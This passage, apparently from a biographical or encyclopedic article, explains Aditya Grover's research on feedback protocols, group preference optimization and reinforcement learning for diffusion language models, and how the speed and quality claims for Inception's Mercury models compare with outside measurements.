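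They used responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model from Stanford, and collected ratings and rankings separately. If one response had a rating of 5 and the other a 4, they counted the first as preferred. They then checked whether the ranking of the same pair gave the same result. It did not in 59.4% of 500 comparisons by people, or in 58% of 42,000 comparisons by GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT. (The paper's introduction swaps these two figures, but its detailed results show which is which.)

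The conflict is less serious than it sounds, because in most of these cases one method produced a tie and the other did not. This will often happen when both responses get a 5. The two methods picked opposite winners in only 14.2% of the human comparisons and 8.9% of GPT-3.5's. People also disagree with one another. In a separate check of rankings, one person's choices matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side called a tie.

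Bansal and colleagues' explanation for the remaining conflicts is uncertain. According to their abstract, people rated denser responses higher but preferred accuracy when comparing two responses. In an example they discuss, however, the people comparing responses preferred the denser one, while those rating responses marked it down.

The team trained one reward model, a program that predicts how good a response is, on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its rankings. Alpaca then generated 64 responses to each prompt, and each reward model picked one. When people judged the results by ranking, Alpaca alone beat an older OpenAI model 33.9% of the time. Using the ratings model to pick responses raised this to 39.2%, and using the rankings model raised it to 45.1%. When people judged by rating instead, the ratings model added 5 percentage points and the rankings model added 4.3, so the rankings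 model no longer had an advantage. A developer who trains and tests with the same method may therefore overestimate how much a model has improved.

### Group Preference Optimization

Reward models usually represent one set of preferences, although people disagree about many things. Training a separate model for each group would take a lot of data and computing. In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) proposed a few-shot method that adapts to a new group from a handful of its answers. They presented it at the ICLR conference in 2024.

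The method, GPO for short, adds a small, separate transformer to an existing language model, which stays unchanged. Training works as follows:

1. The language model turns each survey question, together with one of its possible answers, into an embedding x. The matching number y is the share of a group that chose that answer.
2. The program picks a training group at random and splits its data into a context, where the small transformer sees both x and y, and targets, where it sees only x.
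3. The transformer predicts the missing shares, and training adjusts it to make the true ones more likely.
4. The program repeats this with other groups and other splits.

In symbols, training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

L(θ) = E_{g,m} [ Σ_{i=m+1}^{n} log p_θ(y_i | x_1, …, x_n, y_1, …, y_m) ].

Here θ stands for the transformer's adjustable numbers, g for the group, n for the number of question-answer pairs and m for how many of them are in the context. E means the average over random choices of g and m. The sum adds the log probabilities the transformer assigns to the true shares in the targets. Because it is trained on many groups, the transformer learns to infer a group's other opinions from a few of them. For a new group, it needs some of that group's answers as context but no further training.

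The transformer ignores the order of the context examples, because the order carries no information, and predicts each target independently of the others. Nguyen and Grover had used this design in 2022 for other few-shot problems. The design scored higher than a standard transformer in a direct comparison. Surprisingly, giving GPO a description of the group made its predictions slightly worse. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the small transformer, unlike a language model, lacks the world knowledge needed to use the description.

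To measure success, they compared predicted answers with real ones. For questions whose answers have a natural order, the alignment score for each question is

1 − W / (N − 1),

where N is the number of options. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the least total movement that turns one set of shares into the other, counting both how much moves and how many places it moves. The overall score is the average over all questions.

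Suppose a survey asks how worried people are about floods, and 60% of a group answer "very", 30% "somewhat" and 10% "not at all". A language model predicts 20%, 20% and 60%. To match the survey, 40 percentage points must move two places, from "not at all" to "very", and 10 must move one place, from "not at all" to "somewhat". W is therefore 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.9, and the score is 1 − 0.9/2 = 0.55. A closer prediction of 50%, 35% and 15% has a W of 0.15 and a score of 0.925.

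Zhao and colleagues tested GPO on 22 US groups, defined by traits such as religion, income or party, using 500 questions on which the groups often disagreed. They also tested it on 14 countries, using 2,554 questions. Many of the country questions have answers with no natural order, so the researchers used a different measure of distance for them. They used two language models, Alpaca-7B with 15 context examples and Meta's Llama2-13B-chat with 20. They trained GPO on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and had it predict the answers of the rest.

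On average, GPO scored 7.1% higher than the next best method for the US groups and 8.4% higher for the countries. The runner-up for the US groups was a language model fine-tuned on the same few-shot task. In the tests on countries, that model took about 4.7 times as long to train as GPO. Putting a group's example answers into the prompt, a common technique that takes little compute, gave worse results for the US groups than giving the model no information about the group. GPO also predicted individuals' answers best in a test with 100 people from each of 15 surveys.

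The comparison leaves out a useful baseline, a method that simply predicts the average answer of the training groups. GPO was apparently trained on other groups' answers to the same questions, while most of the competing methods were not. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell how much of GPO's success comes from having learned the public's general opinion. Zhao and colleagues do show examples in which GPO's predictions shift correctly from one group to another, such as for Hindus on climate change.

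The experiments also tested only whether GPO could predict survey answers. To change what a language model writes, a developer would have to use GPO's predictions to train the model, or to select or reweight its responses, much as Grover's earlier importance weighting does for generated samples. Zhao and colleagues describe how to do this but leave testing it on longer responses to future work.

They also note that all the questions were multiple-choice and in English, even for countries where most people speak another language, and that a survey may not represent a whole group. Fitting a group's preferences could make a model less helpful or more harmful, they add, because GPO would reproduce the group's prejudices along with its other opinions. Someone could also misuse it to tailor harmful persuasion to a particular group.

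In CleanCLIP (2023), the group also studied tampering with training data. The paper won a best-paper award at an ICLR workshop on trustworthy models, according to Grover's publication list.

### Public statements about AI

Grover made his fullest public comments on AI in the same Schmidt Sciences interview. Asked whether he shared the emotional strain that many climate researchers describe, he said he lives in two worlds, one with headlines about extreme weather and the future of humanity, and the other with headlines about AI's promise to automate almost everything from cooking to art. He called his attitude "one of cautious optimism", provided that communities can prepare for "these existential challenges". In context, "existential challenges" seems to mean extreme weather and climate change, not dangers from AI.

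He preferred AI to physics-based forecasting mainly because AI can learn patterns from data without anyone having to write down the equations, and because it runs much faster. He argued that this speed would let researchers around the world improve forecasts without access to a national laboratory or supercomputer. Stormer supports this to some extent because it took relatively little computing power to train, although 128 graphics processors are still out of reach for many universities. His own models also still depend on physics. ClimaX learned from physics-based simulations, and ERA5, which both models used, comes partly from the European centre's conventional forecasting model.

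Grover also said that computer scientists entering a new field need to work with its experts, because the hardest part is learning which questions matter and how to measure success. He recommended evidence-based climate policy to young climate scientists as an important area.

Grover does not appear to have commented publicly on catastrophic risks from AI, AI regulation, or the open letters about them. This is not evidence of his views on them.

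## Diffusion language models and the company Inception

Grover works on diffusion language models both at UCLA, where his group publishes methods for training them, and at Inception, which sells them. Most other language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each based on those before it. A diffusion language model starts from masked or noisy text and refines many tokens at once over several runs of the neural network.

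### How a masked diffusion model learns and writes

Diffusion models for images learn to remove random noise from pictures. A word cannot be slightly noisy in the same way, so the most common design for text hides words instead. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, describe the method. Volodymyr Kuleshov co-founded Inception with Grover, so he has a stake in how promising these models look, but the method itself is standard. Training goes as follows:

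1. The program takes a text from the training data and picks a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1.
2. It replaces each token with a blank, called a mask, with probability t.
3. The network looks at the remaining tokens, on both sides of each blank, and predicts the missing ones.
4. Training adjusts the network to give the true tokens a higher probability.

In symbols, training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

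L = E [ (1/t) Σ log p(x_i | z) ].

Here z is the partly masked text, x_i is a hidden token, and the sum runs over all hidden tokens. E means the average over texts, masking rates and choices of what to hide. At t = 0.3, a text of 100 tokens has about 30 hidden tokens, and dividing by 0.3 scales the sum back up to 100 tokens. L is never higher than the log-probability that the model gives the whole text, so maximizing L approximates maximum likelihood training.

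An autoregressive model learns only to predict the next token from the earlier ones. The diffusion model learns to predict masked tokens, whether a few are masked or all of them, so it can write from scratch. It starts with a row of masks and predicts a token for every position. The program keeps the few predictions with the highest confidence, leaves the other positions masked and runs the network again.

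An autoregressive model needs 64 passes to generate a 64-token answer, because it cannot start on a token before finishing the previous one. A diffusion model that finalizes four tokens per pass needs 16.

The basic method works only if the length of the text is known in advance. Most current models therefore write in blocks from left to right, finishing one before starting the next and using diffusion only inside each block. According to Kuleshov and colleagues, the block size is 16 tokens in Nvidia's Nemotron Diffusion, 32 in the open model LLaDA and 256 in Google's DiffusionGemma.

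### What limits the speed

A diffusion model that needs 16 passes where an autoregressive model needs 64 is less than four times as fast, because each of its passes takes longer. An autoregressive model stores its earlier calculations and does new work for only one token per pass, while a diffusion model has to process every position in the block, including those it will leave blank. If each diffusion pass took 1.5 times as long, 16 of them would take as long as 24 autoregressive passes, and the model would be about 2.7 times as fast.

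Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) explains that a graphics processor serving one user spends most of its time reading the model's weights from memory and little on arithmetic. Diffusion gains speed by processing more tokens in each pass, which uses capacity that would otherwise sit idle. A busy server can fill much of that capacity by handling many users' requests together, so diffusion probably helps it less.

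Speculative decoding also speeds up autoregressive models. A small model drafts about eight tokens and the large one checks them in one pass, which yields three to six tokens. DiffusionGemma averages about 20 tokens per pass, finishing a block of 256 in around 12 passes, and writes roughly 1,500 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 processor. Google made it by retraining an autoregressive model, Gemma 4, and it lost some quality in the conversion.

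Fixing more tokens per pass saves time but causes mistakes, because the model chooses each token without seeing its other choices in that pass. Suppose "she sells" and "they sell" are equally likely. Each word then has a 50% chance of being chosen, and a model that picks the two words independently will write "she sell" or "they sells" half the time. If it fixes "she" first, the next pass will almost certainly produce "sells".

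Plain masked diffusion also never revises a token it has filled in. Later versions can turn some tokens back into blanks and try again, a step called remasking. In one comparison that Kuleshov and colleagues present, a remasking model's score for how closely its text resembles real text rose from 0.40 with 1,024 steps to 0.66 with 4,096. Plain masked diffusion scored 0.04 and an autoregressive model 0.76. The extra steps use up some of the time that diffusion saves.

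### d1: reinforcement learning for a diffusion model

Developers often use reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason through a problem in writing before answering. In *d1*, Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tried this on LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. The leading open diffusion models had not yet been trained this way. Siyan Zhao and Devaansh Gupta of UCLA led the work equally. Grover supervised it with Qinqing Zheng of Meta, who had led Online Decision Transformer. Grover's NSF CAREER award and AI2050 fellowship helped fund it.

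Zhao and colleagues started from GRPO, a policy-gradient method. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and the method subtracts the average score from each score. If two of four answers are right and earn one point each, the right ones get +0.5 and the wrong ones get −0.5. As in other policy-gradient methods, training then directly raises the probability of the answers that did well, here those above the average, and makes the others less likely.

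Doing this requires knowing how probable each answer was. An autoregressive model gives the probability of every token given the earlier ones in one pass, and multiplying these gives the probability of the answer. A diffusion model can arrive at the same answer by filling in the blanks in many different orders. Ten tokens can be filled in one at a time in 3,628,800 orders, and the exact probability is a sum over all of them. LLaDA's developers estimated the probability by averaging 128 random samples, which takes too much time and memory to repeat throughout training.

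Zhao and colleagues' version, diffu-GRPO, uses a single pass. It blanks out the whole answer, has the network predict every position at once, and reads off the probability of each token that the model actually wrote. It then treats the tokens as independent:

log π(o | q) ≈ Σ log f(o_k | q′, all masks).

The left side is the log-probability of answer o to question q. On the right, f is the network's prediction for the k-th token, and q′ is the question with some of its tokens randomly masked.

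Masking part of the question gives a slightly different estimate each time, which keeps the model from fitting one batch of answers too closely. This let Zhao and colleagues update the model 12 or even 24 times per batch instead of the usual two, so they needed fewer new answers. Masking 10% or 30% of the question worked best. At 70%, training broke down after about 3,000 steps.

Before reinforcement learning, a supervised stage trained LLaDA on s1K, a set of 1,000 problems whose detailed solutions include checking results and backing out of dead ends. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with answers of up to 256 tokens, the length used in reinforcement learning. GSM8K has school word problems and MATH500 has competition problems. In Countdown, the model must reach a target number using arithmetic on three given numbers, and the Sudoku grids are four by four.

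| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaDA | 76.7 | 32.4 | 19.5 | 6.7 |
| Supervised stage only | 78.8 | 32.6 | 14.5 | 8.5 |
| diffu-GRPO only | 79.8 | 37.2 | 31.3 | 12.9 |
| Both (d1) | 81.1 | 38.6 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Across four tasks and three answer lengths, diffu-GRPO alone beat the original model in all 12 comparisons, while the supervised stage alone beat it in seven. The supervised stage was more useful as preparation for reinforcement learning, since d1, which combines the two, beat diffu-GRPO alone in 11 of the 12. With answers of up to 512 tokens, models trained with the supervised stage also began to correct their own mistakes.

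The gains were much larger on planning than on mathematics, though the planning scores remained low. The largest gain Zhao and colleagues reported was 26.2 percentage points on Countdown, measured at a length of 512 tokens, where the original model did worst. With each model at its best length, the gain is 21.5 points, from 20.7% to 42.2%.

The comparison also somewhat favours reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues tested the models trained with it every 100 steps and reported the best result, but tested the supervised model only at the end of its training. They also trained a separate model for each task in the table, though a single model trained on all four did about as well, with 81.1%, 35.4%, 32.8% and 15.4%. On two sets of programming problems, diffu-GRPO raised the score in 11 of 12 comparisons, while training on s1K, which contains no code, sometimes made the model worse at writing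 it.

Zhao and colleagues kept answers short during training because LLaDA, the open model they used, generated text too slowly for longer ones. Diffusion models are not automatically fast, and LLaDA lacked much of the engineering that commercial diffusion models have.

### Critics of the estimate

Several papers soon objected that diffu-GRPO scores answers under different conditions from those in which the model generates them. During generation, the model uses the tokens it has already fixed, but diffu-GRPO estimates each token's probability with the whole answer hidden. In the example above, a model that fixes one word at a time produces "she sells" half the time and "she sell" almost never, but the one-pass estimate gives each phrase a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

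*DACA-GRPO* (2026) criticises the estimate for this bias and for varying too much because it rests on a single sample. *d2* (2025), from the Cornell group of Grover's co-founder Kuleshov, calls it "theoretically unjustified" to apply the autoregressive formula directly to diffusion models, as Grover's method does.

Zhao and colleagues had presented the estimate as an approximation, and training with it did improve the model. This may be partly because diffu-GRPO uses the ratio between the updated model's estimate and the old model's, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. *Inpainting-Guided Policy Optimization for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledged the estimate's bias but kept it because computing it takes only one pass per model.

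*Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) divides the replacements into two families. Evidence-bound methods hide random parts of the finished answer and average the model's predictions, much as in its original training. The model then sees some of the surrounding words, as it does when writing. *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) takes this approach and changes how the answers are generated to make the estimates vary less. DACA-GRPO similarly splits the answer into K parts and predicts each with the others visible, so with four parts the model sees three quarters of the answer each time.

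Trajectory methods such as d2 record the steps by which the model wrote an answer and add up the log-probabilities of those steps. This matches what the model did more closely but requires more computation. For models that can fill in tokens in any order, Kuleshov and colleagues describe a version of d2 that calculates the sum exactly in one pass. For other models, developers can choose how much accuracy to give up for speed. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients* also found that d2 counted which tokens the model chose but ignored which positions it turned back into blanks. Including the choice of positions greatly improved performance.

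Other work changed what the model is rewarded for. GRPO scores only the finished answer, so it penalizes good early steps in a failed attempt. *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards* (2025) also rewards intermediate steps. *Diffusion-State Policy Optimization for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) treats each partly filled answer as a separate decision and trains the model on how it fills the remaining blanks.

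In October 2026, Kuleshov and colleagues still listed reinforcement learning for diffusion models as an open problem, partly because quality drops when the models generate quickly.

Grover's group has also extended diffusion language models to images with LaViDa (2025). On a standard captioning test, LaViDa scored 4.1 points higher than a comparable autoregressive model and ran nearly twice as fast. Its first author, Shufan Li, was a main contributor to Inception's first model.

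### The founding and funding of Inception

Grover founded Inception in 2024 with Ermon, his former doctoral adviser, and Kuleshov, a professor at Cornell. Ermon is chief executive and Grover is chief technology officer. The company started in Palo Alto, California, and by October 2026 gave its location as Redwood City.

In November 2025 Inception announced that it had raised $50 million in a round led by Menlo Ventures (insideHPC, 2025). The other investors were Mayfield, Innovation Endeavors, Snowflake Ventures, Databricks and the venture arms of Nvidia and Microsoft. Nvidia was already an investor when reports of its takeover talks appeared a year later.

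The announcement says the founders "led the development" of several important technologies, including decision transformers. This overstates Grover's role, because other researchers led the original Decision Transformer paper.

### Mercury, from code completion to a general model

Inception's models are all called Mercury. The first, released in February 2025, was Mercury Coder, which writes computer code and came in two sizes, Mini and Small. *Mercury* (Khanna, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured speeds of 1,109 tokens per second for Mini and 737 for Small on Nvidia H100 processors. According to the paper, this is up to ten times the speed of other companies' fast models, with similar quality. On Copilot Arena, where developers choose between code suggestions from different models, Mercury came second on quality and first on speed.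 The paper lists the three founders as senior authors in alphabetical order, so it does not show what Grover contributed.

Mercury 2 followed on 20 February 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mercury 2*. The text-only model was Inception's first to reason before answering. In October, Inception announced that *TIME* had put Mercury 2 on its list of the best inventions of 2026. Mercury 2.5 came out on 8 September 2026 and Mercury 3 on 19 October.

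| Model | Speed according to Inception (tokens per second) | Later outside measurement | Models that Inception compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury 2 | 1,009 | 455 | Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5 Mini |
| Mercury 2.5 | 1,107 | 728 | Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Luna (Low), Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
| Mercury 3 | 1,068 | none found | Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna |

The models in the last column are the small, cheap and fast ones that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell alongside their strongest models. Mercury 3 is Inception's best model, but it competes with these smaller models rather than the strongest ones. Jason Hiner's *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics* (2026) likewise places it level with "low- and mid-tier models".

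The third-party speeds in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *Inception*, in autumn 2026. They vary considerably with server load and other conditions. At another time, Artificial Analysis measured 794 tokens per second for Mercury 2 and 746 for Mercury 2.5. All of these speeds are well below the company's figures, but still fast.

The outside evidence on quality is less favourable. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* describes a "40% increase in intelligence" over Mercury 2. On Artificial Analysis's index, which combines ten tests of knowledge, coding and office work, Mercury 2.5 scored 12 and Mercury 2 scored 11. In an earlier set of results, Mercury 2 led by 14 to 12. Inception may have used tests on which the improvement was larger.

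A reasoning model can generate many tokens per second and still be slow to reply, because it first writes tokens that are not part of its answer. Ermon told Hiner that Mercury 3 was "almost instant". Artificial Analysis found that Mercury 2.5 took 3.6 seconds to produce the first token of its answer, and about two seconds in a later measurement.

Nearly all the evidence about Mercury 3 comes from Inception. According to the company's *Diffusion at Scale*, the model beats GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 across a range of tests while running four to eight times as fast. It can take in a million tokens at once and normally costs $0.20 per million tokens read and $0.70 per million written. One customer, TinyFish AI, reported that Mercury 3 completed half of 50 web-navigation tasks, more than the larger GPT-6.1-Sol, but did not give the other model's score. The day after the launch, Constantin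 (2026) noted in *Inception's Mercury 3* that no outside group had published a test of the model. In late November, Artificial Analysis still listed only Mercury 2 and 2.5.

Inception argues that Mercury 3 settles whether diffusion language models improve with size as autoregressive ones do. The model is more than 40 times as large as the first Mercury and, by the company's account, three times as capable. Inception has not disclosed Mercury 3's actual size, so outsiders cannot compare it with an autoregressive model of the same size. Some studies found that diffusion models need 16 times as much computing power in training as autoregressive ones to predict text equally well, though later work has improved on this. In the month of the launch, Kuleshov and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet trained a diffusion language model at the scale of the leading autoregressive ones.
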